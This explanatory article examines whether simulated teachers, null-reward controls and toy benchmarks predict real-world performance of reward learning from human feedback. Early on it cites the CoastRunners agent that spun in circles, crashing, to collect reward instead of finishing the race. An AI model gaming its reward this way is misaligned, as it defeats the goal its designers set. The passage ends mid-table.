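# Do simulated and toy-task results predict how reward learning from humans performs in deployment?

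## How machines learn rewards from people, and how the methods are tested

Methods for reward learning from human feedback turn people's judgements of a system's behaviour into a numerical reward, then train the system to score well on it. They are a form of reinforcement learning, which is machine learning by trial and error. The system chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, receives a reward at each step, and adjusts the policy to raise its return, the sum of those rewards over a clip or an episode.

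Usually an engineer writes the reward by hand, which is easy for a game with a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder example of a robot that should scramble an egg, where it is unclear what reward to write. Hand-written rewards also go wrong in ways their writers did not foresee. *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) describes an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that collected the most reward by spinning in a circle, on fire and crashing into other boats, instead of finishing the race. People can often recognise good behaviour that they can neither program nor perform themselves, and reward learning makes use of this ability. Developers have applied it to simulated walkers, robot arms, image generators and, most visibly, language models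 such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

Properly testing such a method requires people, and sometimes a physical machine. Many researchers start with a cheaper test, in which a program gives feedback in a person's place on a simulated or toy task, and a hand-written reward scores the outcome. Deployment means use by the intended people, on the intended machine or product. The predictive validity of the cheaper test is how well its results forecast results in deployment.

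### The feedback loop

The modern loop comes from Christiano and colleagues, who scaled up earlier work on learning from preferences to deep neural networks. The loop has five steps.

1. A policy, often a random one at first, acts in the environment, and the program stores recordings of what happened.
2. The program cuts short clips from the recordings (one to two seconds long in the 2017 work) and picks pairs to show. A common choice is to fit several reward models at once and pick the pairs on which they disagree most.
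3. A teacher watches each pair and gives a preference label: the first clip is better, the second is better, or they tie.
4. The program fits a reward model to the labels. This is a function, normally a neural network, that gives a number to behaviour, and fitting pushes it to give higher totals to the clips the teacher preferred.
5. The policy trains on the reward model's numbers with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. Its behaviour changes, which yields new recordings, and the cycle starts again.

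The cycle repeats because a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what the teacher has already judged. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the start of training on the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to long rallies. New labels on the policy's current behaviour correct such errors, but they add work because each training run produces its own clips, which need their own labels. Offline studies avoid this work by having the teacher label a fixed set of recordings once. Developers of language models generally take a similar approach, using written answers as clips and fitting the reward model once (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

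### From comparisons to numbers

Fitting the reward model needs a rule that connects numbers to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write R(A) for the return that the reward model gives to clip A. The probability that the teacher prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

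Suppose clip A has a return of 3 and clip B a return of 2. The formula gives a probability of 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 0.73, that the teacher prefers A. If the teacher chooses A, the reward model's penalty is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the teacher chooses B, the penalty is −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total penalty over all the labels.

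The formula uses only the difference between the two returns. Returns of 103 and 102 also give 73%, so comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine where the reward's zero lies. Returns of 6 and 4 give 88%, so the size of the gap expresses how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. A simulated teacher is a program that gives feedback in place of a person. It usually computes the two returns from the task reward (the benchmark's hand-written reward) and picks the clip with the larger one, so in its simplest form, unlike a person, it picks A every time. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance of a random answer.

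Comparisons are the most common input, but people can also give ratings, corrections or demonstrations. With ratings, the teacher scores a single clip with a number, and the reward model learns to reproduce that number. With corrections, the teacher changes the behaviour while it is happening, for example by pushing a robot arm onto a better path, and the algorithm treats the changed version as better than the original. With demonstrations, the teacher performs the task, and the algorithm infers a reward that would explain the performance.

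### What a study can simulate

In such an experiment, the teacher who gives the feedback, the environment in which the policy acts, and the judge who scores the final result can each be real or simulated. Researchers often report only that they ran "simulated experiments", without specifying how many of the three were simulated.

The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues describes several test designs, which differ in their tasks and in whether people or programs judge the behaviour. B-Pref, a benchmark of simulated control tasks, uses programmed teachers with some human-like irrationality built in. In the MineRL BASALT competition, entrants train agents on Minecraft tasks described only in words, and people compare the agents' behaviour in pairs. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained language models on human feedback in 2022, had labellers rate the models' answers to a set of test prompts.

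| Design | Teacher | Environment | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, benchmark runs with a programmed teacher | Program | Simulated robots, Atari games | Task reward |
| The same benchmarks with human labels | People, mostly contractors | Simulated robots, Atari games | Task reward |
| The same method teaching a backflip | The researchers | Simulated robot | People watching video |
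| B-Pref | Program with built-in errors | Simulated control tasks | Task reward |
| MineRL BASALT | People | Minecraft | People comparing pairs |
| Ouyang and colleagues | People | Written prompts | People rating answers |

When a study simulates all three parts, it usually uses the task reward both to generate the labels and to score the result. A high score shows that the method can recover a known function from comparisons generated by that function, but the experiment involves no real person's preferences. The result is still useful, because a method that fails on clean labels will probably not do better on messy ones.

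When experimenters replace only the simulated teacher with real people, those people may want something that the task reward does not measure, or fail to see something that it does. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large motor torques from their robot tasks because a person watching a video cannot see a torque. Other experimenters give participants part of the answer by telling them what to want. In a task about swinging up a pole, Muslimani and Taylor advised participants to prefer the clip in which the pole had swung higher, and to rank a pole spinning in full circles below one that barely moved. The instructions in *CRED* (2026), a study of how to choose the pairs that a robot shows to people, mentioned that routes across grass might use more energy.

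Tests of conversational assistants use a simulated user, a language model that plays the person talking to the assistant. It is part of the assistant's environment as much as a source of teaching. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used such models to replay real working sessions in which people had built web apps, games and other products with an assistant's help.

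### Four things a test might predict

The claim that simulated results "predict" real ones can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others.

A prediction can concern the absolute level of performance, such as whether a policy that succeeds in 80% of simulated trials will also succeed in 80% of real ones. Anyone deciding whether a product is good enough to release needs to know its real success rate, but that is hard to predict from simulation.

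Predicting how methods rank is a more modest goal than predicting their success rates. Suppose methods A and B succeed in 80% and 60% of simulated trials, and in 45% and 30% of real ones. The simulated rates are far too high, but A is better in both settings, so a researcher who used them to choose between the methods would choose correctly. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) say explicitly that they aim for relative performance rather than a one-to-one copy of what a robot does in reality.

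Predicting a method's score and predicting how methods rank require different experiments. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports one method's scores on seven simulated datasets, using labels from a scripted teacher and from humans. The averages were close, at 78.6 with the scripted teacher and 75.5 with humans, although on one walking dataset the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. This is useful evidence about how well the method scores with human labels, at least in the simulator, but it cannot show whether another method would have scored higher with those labels, because only one was tested.

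A test might also predict the direction of an effect, meaning whether performance rises or falls when one thing changes, such as the number of labels, the teacher's error rate or the position of an object on the table. A simulation can get the direction right and the size wrong. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. It runs the same robot policies in a reference environment and in a world model, a neural network that generates the images the robot would see. For pairs of slightly different scenes, it counts how often the success rate moves in the same direction in both environments and averages the gap between the two changes. If moving a basket cuts success from 90% to 40% in the reference environment but only from 90% to 80% in the world model, the direction is correct and the size is off by 40 percentage points.

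A world model can match a policy's success rate and still get the kind of failure wrong. In one case from Zhang and colleagues, the policy grasps a cloth and drops it in the reference run, but tries to grasp the basket in the run generated by the world model. Both runs count as failures, so the success rates agree, but an engineer would work on the grip after seeing the first and on the choice of target after seeing the second. Across seven world models, generated and reference runs agreed only weakly on the stage at which policies failed, even for the model that best tracked success rates. For a released product, the kind of failure may be the most important thing to predict, since a dropped cloth and a collision with a person could count the same in a table of success rates. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), another study of world models, also calls for preserving the "risk profile" of real robots,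 though its central measure is a correlation of rankings.

The same split appears with simulated users. Zhou and colleagues compared six simulators, and the one that best recovered the ranking of assistants was not the one that behaved most like real people.

### Why researchers use stand-ins, and how often

Labels can be cheap. Christiano and colleagues reported that contractors answered a query in three to five seconds, and put the cost of 5,000 labels at about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, compared with about 25 dollars for computing. A study with recruited participants can take much more time per label. Muslimani and Taylor ran sessions of 1 to 1.5 hours to collect 40 or 48 labels, which would have taken about four minutes at the contractors' pace. Consent forms, instructions, example videos and a practice round took up some of the remaining time, and waiting for the agent to train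 presumably took more. Muslimani and Taylor chose two simple tasks because these needed few labels. Their simulated experiments tested four algorithms, with and without their proposed addition, on nine tasks with five random seeds each, a total of 360 training runs that few researchers would attempt with volunteers.

Besides being faster and cheaper, simulated users make it easier to compare two methods fairly. People learn the task as they go, grow tired, and differ from one another. A simulated user carries over no learning or fatigue between trials, and the experimenter can set its accuracy and measure the effect. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, but they call results from simulated users "indicative" and reserve human trials for agents that are complete or stable.

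Synthetic feedback also lets researchers measure exactly how far a learned policy falls short, because the task reward is known. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues argue that synthetic feedback should be at the core of every evaluation because it makes experiments cheap and comparisons between methods consistent and fair. They also note that practical applications generally have no known reward from which to compute this feedback. Reward learning is therefore easiest to test on tasks that don't need it, because their reward is already known.

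A common compromise is to test methods in simulation first and with people at the end. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) follows its simulated comparisons with a study of eight people. *CRED* also used its simulation results to choose which methods to test with its 25 participants. It left out one competing method that had performed about as well in simulation as a simpler version of itself. This saved participants' time but assumed that the two versions would also have performed about equally with human teachers. Results from toy environments may also fail to carry over to other tasks. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites a technique that adds human feedback to the reward. All types of users found it easy and effective in a gridworld, a small board of squares, but it was ineffective in the video game Infinite Mario even when experts used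 it.

Muslimani and Taylor reviewed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and report that fewer than half tested their algorithms with people other than the studies' own authors. They found the studies by searching Google Scholar for three key phrases and following the citations of two popular papers. They included conference, journal and workshop papers, but excluded unpublished preprints, purely theoretical work and anything on large language or foundation models.

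Their list shows 22 studies with outside participants and 23 without. One 2023 paper by Metcalf and colleagues appears in both groups, so there are 44 papers and the share is either 48% or 50%. "About half" is the safer reading, and the way they gathered the papers doesn't support a more precise figure. The list also leaves out studies of language models, which matters more because human labels are much more common there. Among the studies with outside participants, only 41% included non-experts, and none described its participants' backgrounds in enough detail. Eighteen report the number of participants, which ranges from 4 to 143 with a median of 19.

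A "yes" on the list can also mean little more than a small human study after a large simulated one, as in Muslimani and Taylor's own paper. The four algorithms they set out to improve (PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and MRN) all come from papers listed as "no", so a new method that beats them on the usual benchmark has beaten methods that their inventors never tested on outside participants.

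## Checking that a benchmark depends on the learned reward

A policy trained on a learned reward can score well for reasons unrelated to that reward. The recordings it learned from may already show good behaviour, or the rules of the environment may reveal the goal. To check for this, an experimenter replaces the learned reward with a null reward, which is constant, zero or random, and trains the policy again. If the score barely changes, the benchmark can't show whether the reward model learned anything.

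### Replacing the rewards in recorded data

The problem is easiest to see in offline reinforcement learning, where the policy trains on a fixed set of recordings without trying actions itself. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) checked 17 datasets from D4RL, a popular collection of such recordings. They trained four offline algorithms (AWR, BCQ, BEAR and CQL) with three versions of the reward: the true task reward, a constant equal to the dataset's average reward, and zero. They scored all the policies with the true reward and averaged the scores over three random seeds.

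The table gives the results for three datasets. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot has to run, and in Maze2D, a ball has to reach a target. Each cell lists the return after training with true, average and zero rewards, in that order.

| Dataset | AWR | BCQ | BEAR | CQL | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 1152 / 1193 / 964 | 922 / 745 / 842 | 1564 / 1749 / 1602 | 1710 / 2205 / 2099 | 18 |
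| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | 4138 / 3935 / 3830 | 3400 / 2659 / 3185 | 4998 / 3920 / 4283 | 5603 / 1145 / −512 | −286 |
| Maze2D-medium | 135 / 31 / 35 | 107 / 23 / 29 | 19 / 30 / 23 | 108 / 34 / 20 | 45 |

On Hopper-medium, three of the four algorithms did better with a constant reward than with the true one. On Maze2D-medium, AWR, BCQ and CQL did much worse without the true reward, scoring below a random policy. BEAR scored below random there even with the true reward, so its score had little room to fall.

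Shin and colleagues attribute the difference to what the recordings contain. An offline algorithm cannot try unrecorded actions, so it keeps the policy close to the recorded ones. If an expert made all the recordings, staying close to them is enough to score well. On the HalfCheetah expert data, BEAR scored 11,329 with the true reward and 10,628 with every reward set to zero. The maze recordings show the ball travelling to many randomly chosen targets, so a policy that imitates them wanders, and only the reward indicates where it should stop.

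Similar scores can mean that the algorithm failed with both rewards, rather than that the data were good enough on their own. AWR failed this way on the same expert data, scoring 468 with the true reward and 493 with zeros. The result also depends on the algorithm. On HalfCheetah-medium-replay, replacing the true reward with its average reduced AWR's return by 5% and CQL's by 80%. A dataset that passes the check with one algorithm therefore needs checking again with another.

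The mathematics of AWR, or advantage-weighted regression, shows how a reward with no information in it can still teach something. AWR copies recorded actions but gives each one a weight,

$$w = \exp\left(\frac{R - V}{\beta}\right)$$

where R is the return that followed the action in the recording, V is the return that the algorithm expects from that situation, and β controls how strongly the difference counts. If all rewards are zero, R and V are both zero and every weight is 1. The algorithm then copies all the recorded actions equally, which is known as behavioural cloning.

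When episodes vary in length, a positive constant reward gives more weight to actions from longer episodes, because R is proportional to the number of steps left in the episode. Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, so a constant reward favours recordings in which it stayed up. The scores fit this explanation. AWR did better with the average reward than with zeros on all five Hopper datasets, but the average had no consistent advantage on HalfCheetah, where every episode has the same length.

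### Why a wrong reward can beat copying

Null rewards sometimes produce much better policies than behavioural cloning does, so copying is not the whole explanation. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents with several offline algorithms. They used the true reward, zeros, random numbers, and the true reward with its sign flipped, so that the agent was rewarded for doing badly. The table shows the scores of one algorithm, ATAC, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level.

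| Dataset | True | Zero | Random | Flipped | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 53.3 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 26.7 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-expert | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 67.9 |

Li and colleagues attribute the Hopper-medium result to the combination of pessimistic algorithms and recordings biased in a helpful direction. Many offline algorithms are pessimistic, which means they treat any situation the recordings don't cover as the worst case. The resulting policies learn to stay in covered situations over the long term, which is the "survival instinct" of the title. A Hopper recording stops at a fall, so a policy can stay in covered situations for long only by continuing to hop. On Hopper-medium, longer recordings also have almost proportionally higher returns.

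The effect weakens when the data contain many ways to survive. The medium-replay recordings come from many different policies, some much better than others, and ATAC needed the true reward to tell them apart. All HalfCheetah recordings run for 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate how fast the runner is. With mixed medium and expert data, ATAC scored about half as much without the true reward as with it.

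Two details of the experiment make these scores harder to interpret. Li and colleagues chose the algorithms' settings separately for each reward by looking at the true score, which a developer without a task reward could not do, so the null scores are closer to a best case. They also deleted the final step of each fall from the Hopper data, but only for the wrong-reward runs. With the true reward on Hopper-medium, this deletion changed ATAC's score only from 84.8 to 88.1, but it lowered CQL's from 85.0 to 46.3. The deletion alone could therefore explain why CQL scored only 55.0 with zero rewards, so that score is not clear evidence that the reward matters. To avoid this problem, a null-reward run should change only the reward.

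This robustness can be useful. Li and colleagues point out that a developer who collects only safe recordings may get a safe policy even from a poor reward. That is a good reason to use offline methods, but it isn't evidence for any particular method of learning rewards, since a reward of zero everywhere would have worked as well. The benefit depends on the recordings showing roughly what the user wants. If they mostly show unwanted behaviour, Li and colleagues warn that even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

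### When the end of an episode gives the goal away

Online training, in which the policy acts in the environment and learns from the results, gives the policy no recordings to copy, but the environment's rules can still reveal the goal. Hopper's task reward is 1 for each step the robot stays up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. If the reward is instead a constant 1 per step, the episode still ends when the robot falls, so the agent collects more reward by staying up longer. A reward model that outputs this constant has learned nothing about hopping from its teacher, but it will still train the agent not to fall.

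*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which a constant reward of about 0.69 per step led to a return of 1,000 on Hopper, around a third of expert level. A robot that stood still for a full 1,000-step episode would earn about the same. The paper also cites agents trained with no game reward, only a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. These agents tend to score well on Atari games, where a player who makes the wrong moves often dies or gets stuck and sees nothing new.

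The sign of the constant also matters if episodes can end early. A reward model that gives +1 everywhere and one that gives −1 everywhere fit the labels equally well when clips are the same length, but the first trains an agent to keep the episode going and the second trains an agent to end it.

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two environments to expose this fault as part of *DERAIL*, a set of small diagnostic tasks. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every step is worth +1 in one version, so the best policy is to stay, and −1 in the other, so the best policy is to leave. They tested three implementations of GAIL, a method that learns from demonstrations. Two matched the expert when staying was right and did worse than random when leaving was right. The third did the reverse. On an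 ordinary benchmark that rewards survival, the first two would have looked like better learners than the third because of a quirk in their code.

Freire and colleagues also ran an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' preference method on the pair, with labels computed from the true reward. Its scores ranged from random to expert level. Every comparison was a tie because the clips were of equal length and every step had the same reward. The reward model therefore kept its random initial values, which in some runs happened to produce the right behaviour. Anyone who looked only at those runs would mistake them for successful reward learning.

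### Tasks that a null reward cannot solve

The DERAIL pair works because any fixed bias that helps in one version hurts in the other. The same idea can be applied to recorded data by training opposite behaviours from one dataset. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of random movement in CartPole, a task with a pole hinged to a moving cart. Every episode ran for exactly 200 steps, so its length carried no information. They used these recordings to train one policy to spin the pole clockwise and another to spin it anticlockwise, both while keeping the cart in view. The random recordings show each behaviour for about 72 steps per episode, while the trained policies reached 128 steps clockwise and 190 anticlockwise. A null reward could not produce both improvements, because it would give the same policy for both requests and one policy cannot spin the pole both ways at once.

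The BASALT competition removed the task reward. Shah and colleagues chose Minecraft because players pursue many different goals in it, so survival is weak evidence that an agent is doing what the designer wants. The four tasks were to find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, build an animal pen in a village and fill it, and build a house in the style of the village. Human judges chose between pairs of agents, and the TrueSkill rating system turned their choices into scores. The organisers of the 2022 contest, described in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023), also ranked entries by human judgement with TrueSkill.

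This design makes it much harder to do well by accident, but it doesn't isolate the reward model's effect. The 2021 rules let entrants use almost any technique, including copying the organisers' demonstrations. The final score also measures an agent only against the other entries, so the winner of a weak field could still be bad at building houses. To show that its reward model helped, a team would need to enter a second agent, identical except for a null reward, and have the same people judge both. The organisers' imitation baseline is a useful comparison, but it differs from a reward-learning entry in more than the reward.

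### Running the control and reading the result

The control needs three scores from the same algorithm, data, settings and rules for ending episodes: one with the learned reward, one with a null reward and one with the true reward. The share of the available gain that the learned reward earned is then

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{learned} - \text{null}}{\text{true} - \text{null}}$$

Suppose the true reward leads to a score of 100, the learned reward to 95 and the null reward to 90. The learned reward recovered half of the possible improvement over the null reward, 5 points out of 10. Reporting that it recovered 95% of the performance would be misleading, because 90 of those points were available without it.

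A single null reward may not be enough. On Hopper, AWR scored quite differently with a reward of zero than with the dataset's average reward, and in online tasks a positive and a negative constant can have opposite effects. It is safer to run several null rewards and use the best score as the null.

Comparing a method with a random policy doesn't show whether a benchmark depends on the learned reward; that takes a comparison with a null reward. Shin and colleagues report their reward-learning results on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the true reward scores 100. On HalfCheetah-medium-replay, their five ways of choosing which clips to compare all scored between 94.0 and 100.0, but AWR with the average reward, which is a constant, would score 95.4. If the scale is reset so that this constant reward scores 0 and the true reward scores 1, a method at 96.2 scores about 0.17, and the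 method at 94.0 scores −0.30, which is worse than the constant reward.

Maze2D-medium shows much more clearly whether the score depends on the learned reward. Shin and colleagues also ran a pilot study there with six people, pooled their labels, and chose 15 comparisons from the pool by disagreement among reward models. The resulting policy scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and 34.5 for the better null, so the learned reward's share of the gap between them is 0.88. This is still a simulated maze with one known target, but the policy's score clearly depended on the people's labels.

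The HalfCheetah shares also show that the calculation is unstable when the true and null scores are close. A difference of 2.2 points on the published scale moved the share by almost half. If each of the three scores has a standard error of 2 points, a share of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.25 when the gap between the true and null scores is 10 points, and about 0.04 when the gap is 60. When the gap is small compared with the noise, it is better to report the three scores and conclude that the benchmark can't be used to answer the question.

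If the null scores higher than the true reward, the share is misleading even without noise. On Hopper-medium, ATAC scored 84.8 with the true reward and 94.0 with all rewards set to zero. A learned reward that led to a score of 90 would have a share of 0.43, even though it did worse than the zero rewards.

Dividing the loss from removing the reward by the true score can produce very large percentages when that score is small. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, used this formula to decide which datasets needed a reward. On the HalfCheetah dataset of random movement, the true score was only 11.0, and the loss was 539%. The 2023 version divides by the gap between the true score and the worst baseline, which gives 20% for the same runs, right at the threshold for keeping the dataset.

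The control also matters when comparing human and simulated teachers. If a null reward scores 90 on a benchmark, labels from people and labels from a program may both lead to scores near 90, no matter how much the labels disagree.

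## How simulated teachers are built and how people differ from them

Even a benchmark whose results depend on the learned reward can mislead, because its simulated teacher may answer in ways no person would. The simplest simulated teacher always prefers the clip with the higher return. Its answers reflect everything the task reward measures, don't get worse with fatigue, and don't change from one day to the next. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) notes that the main earlier studies tested their methods with this ideal teacher, and calls such tests unrealistic.

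An error-free teacher also doesn't match the reward model's Bradley-Terry formula, which allows for some wrong choices. If the teacher never makes any, training can keep lowering the loss by pushing the predicted returns of the two clips further apart. The labels then determine which clip is better but not by how much. Lee and colleagues keep the gap from growing indefinitely by limiting the reward model's output to a fixed range.

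### The B-Pref teacher, fault by fault

Lee and colleagues built a teacher with five adjustable faults. It handles each pair of clips in four steps.

1. If both returns fall below a skip threshold, the teacher discards the pair. This imitates a person who sees two useless clips and declines to choose.
2. If the two returns differ by less than a tie threshold, the teacher calls a tie.
3. Otherwise it picks a clip at random, using the probability below.
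4. With probability ε, it then reverses its answer, like a person who presses the wrong key.

The probability in step 3 is the Bradley-Terry formula with two extra parameters:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(A_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(A_t)\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(B_t)\right)}$$

H is the number of steps in a clip, r(A_t) is the task reward at step t of clip A, and β controls how random the choice is. At β = 0 the teacher picks either clip with equal probability, and as β grows it approaches the error-free teacher. At β = 1 and γ = 1 the formula reduces to the basic one, which gave a 73% chance of choosing a clip with a return of 3 over one with a return of 2.

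The parameter γ makes the simulated teacher short-sighted by giving earlier steps in a clip less weight. With γ = 0.9, the last step has a weight of 1, the step before it 0.9, and the step before that 0.81. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, so a robot that stumbles early and recovers looks almost as good to the teacher as one that never stumbled.

A mistake rate of ε = 0.1 changes the 73% example as follows. The teacher ends up with the better clip if it chose correctly and did not slip, or chose wrongly and slipped:

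$$0.731 \times 0.9 + 0.269 \times 0.1 \approx 0.685$$

The better clip now wins about 68% of the time. A reward model that doesn't account for the slips will estimate the gap between the returns as 0.78 instead of 1. Larger gaps shrink more. A true gap of 5 is estimated as 2.1, and no estimate can exceed about 2.2, because the better clip never wins more than 90% of the time. With enough labels, random slips therefore preserve the order of the clips, but they make excellent behaviour look only slightly better than good behaviour.

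Lee and colleagues tested one fault at a time, with these settings:

| Teacher | Fault | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | β approaching infinity, γ = 1, ε = 0 |
| Stoc | Random choices | β = 1 |
| Myopic | Extra weight on late steps | γ = 0.9 |
| Mistake | Reversed answers | ε = 0.1 |
| Skip | Discards pairs of poor clips | Threshold at 10% of the policy's current average |
| Equal | Calls ties | Same threshold |

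The thresholds scale with the policy's average return. If the policy earns 500 over an episode of 1,000 steps, it averages 25 over a 50-step clip, and the threshold is 2.5. If it later earns 900, the threshold rises to 4.5, and a pair of clips that once got a preference may get a tie.

How often the Stoc teacher makes mistakes at β = 1 depends on the scale of the reward. On Button-press, where a robot arm pushes a button, the task reward goes up to 10 per step. Two 50-step clips that differ by only 0.1 per step have returns 5 apart, and the teacher picks the better one 99.3% of the time. It makes mistakes almost only on clips that are nearly identical. With the same β, it could make many more mistakes on a task with smaller rewards.

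### What the faults do to an algorithm

The B-Pref experiments tested two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. PrefPPO is an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. PEBBLE explores before collecting any labels and recalculates the rewards for its past experience whenever the reward model changes. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, whose labels can be wrong. Lee and colleagues also tried softening the labels to account for errors when training the reward model, but this barely helped on a walking task with the Mistake teacher.

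On Quadruped, the harder walking task, the algorithms learned more from the Skip and Equal teachers than from the error-free Oracle. A method's performance with the Oracle is therefore not an upper limit on how well it can do. A likely reason is that the Oracle has to prefer one clip even when the two barely differ, so the reward model learns a distinction that hardly matters.

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), a later robotics study, gives exact figures. Its method starts from a rough reward known in advance, called a prior, and learns a correction to it from preference labels. The researchers tested it on Button-press with B-Pref's noisy teachers. The table shows the final success rates in per cent.

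| Training method | Stoc teacher | 10% of labels reversed | 15% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward, no teacher | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Standard preference learning | 71.8 | 16.0 | 2.3 |
| Correction to a hand-written prior | 98.5 | 98.8 | 46.0 |
| Correction to a prior written by a language model | 94.9 | 91.3 | 48.7 |
| Correction to a prior learned from demonstrations | 86.6 | 46.5 | 28.8 |

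The Stoc column uses PEBBLE and the other two use a different algorithm, MRN, with longer training, so the drop from 71.8 to 16.0 is not due to the teacher alone. The two columns with reversed labels can be compared with each other. With five more wrong labels in every hundred, the score for standard preference learning falls from 16.0% to 2.3%, and the score for the best of the new variants falls by about half.

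The size of the improvement also depends on the teacher. With the hand-written prior, the new method beats the standard one by 27 points in the first column, 83 in the second and 44 in the third. If real labellers behaved like the teacher in the first or third column, the second column's result would greatly overstate how much the method helps. The experiment doesn't show which teacher is most like a person.

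Researchers still rely on these noise models. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, simulated 30 users who rated clips as good or bad. All the users judged by the same three features of the movement, such as stability and energy use, but weighted them differently, and they called a clip good if the weighted score passed 0.5. A real user might care about other features. For the noisy runs, the program drew one of the five B-Pref faults for each label, which altered 16% or 28% of the labels. The researchers left tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

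Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, add noise more plausibly, by disturbing the returns of clips before comparing them. This mostly reverses the labels of clips whose returns are nearly equal. Their program also converts returns into ratings from 1 to 10, and takes demonstrations and corrections from the best of several trained policies. They leave the task of finding realistic noise levels for each type of feedback to studies with people.

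### People judge decisions, not only rewards

All of these teachers start from the sum of rewards in a clip and then blur it. People may be working from a different quantity. Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far its decisions fell short of the best ones available. If each action always has the same effect, the regret of a clip is

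$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left(\text{sum of rewards} + V^*(\text{end})\right)$$

where V* is the highest return still obtainable from a position.

Suppose a delivery van is five moves from its destination. Each move gives a reward of −1, each coin on the road gives +1, and arriving gives +50, so the best obtainable return is 45. In clip A, the van makes three moves away from the destination and passes a coin on each, for a sum of 0. The coins stay in place and can be collected again on the way back, so the van can still earn 44. In clip B, it drives three moves straight towards the destination, for a sum of −3, and can still earn 48. The regret is 45 − (0 + 44) = 1 for A and 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 for B. Under the usual formula, a teacher who judges by summed reward prefers A 95% of the time, compared with 27% for a teacher who judges by regret.

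The two rules agree if both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the task, again assuming that actions have fixed effects. They can disagree when clips stop before the task ends, as the one- or two-second clips in robot experiments usually do.

Knox and colleagues found that regret fitted a set of human preferences better than summed reward did, and that rewards learned under the regret rule were closer to the true reward. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules and rewards of a delivery game like the one above, then asked them to choose between pairs of short routes. The control groups got no hint about how to choose. In the four experiments where actions had fixed effects, a strict regret rule predicted 56% to 73% of their choices, and a strict summed-reward rule predicted 49% to 60%. Guessing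 would get about half right.

The lowest figures come from an experiment whose pairs were chosen partly to show differences between the two rules, so they may exaggerate how badly summed reward does in general. Regret still led by 13 to 15 points in the other experiments, which mostly used random three-move routes. The task was a small grid with known rewards, and participants had just learned what everything was worth. Both rules may be a worse fit for people watching an unfamiliar robot.

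### Trying to make people fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether they could get people to answer as the algorithm assumes. They ran three studies and two follow-ups. In the first study, they displayed each route's summed reward or its regret next to the picture, which is impossible in practice because it requires the true reward. In the second, they trained people to calculate one of the two quantities and choose by it. In the third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes or one about decision-making.

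The table shows how many choices each strict rule predicted, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that rule.

| Intervention | People per group | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
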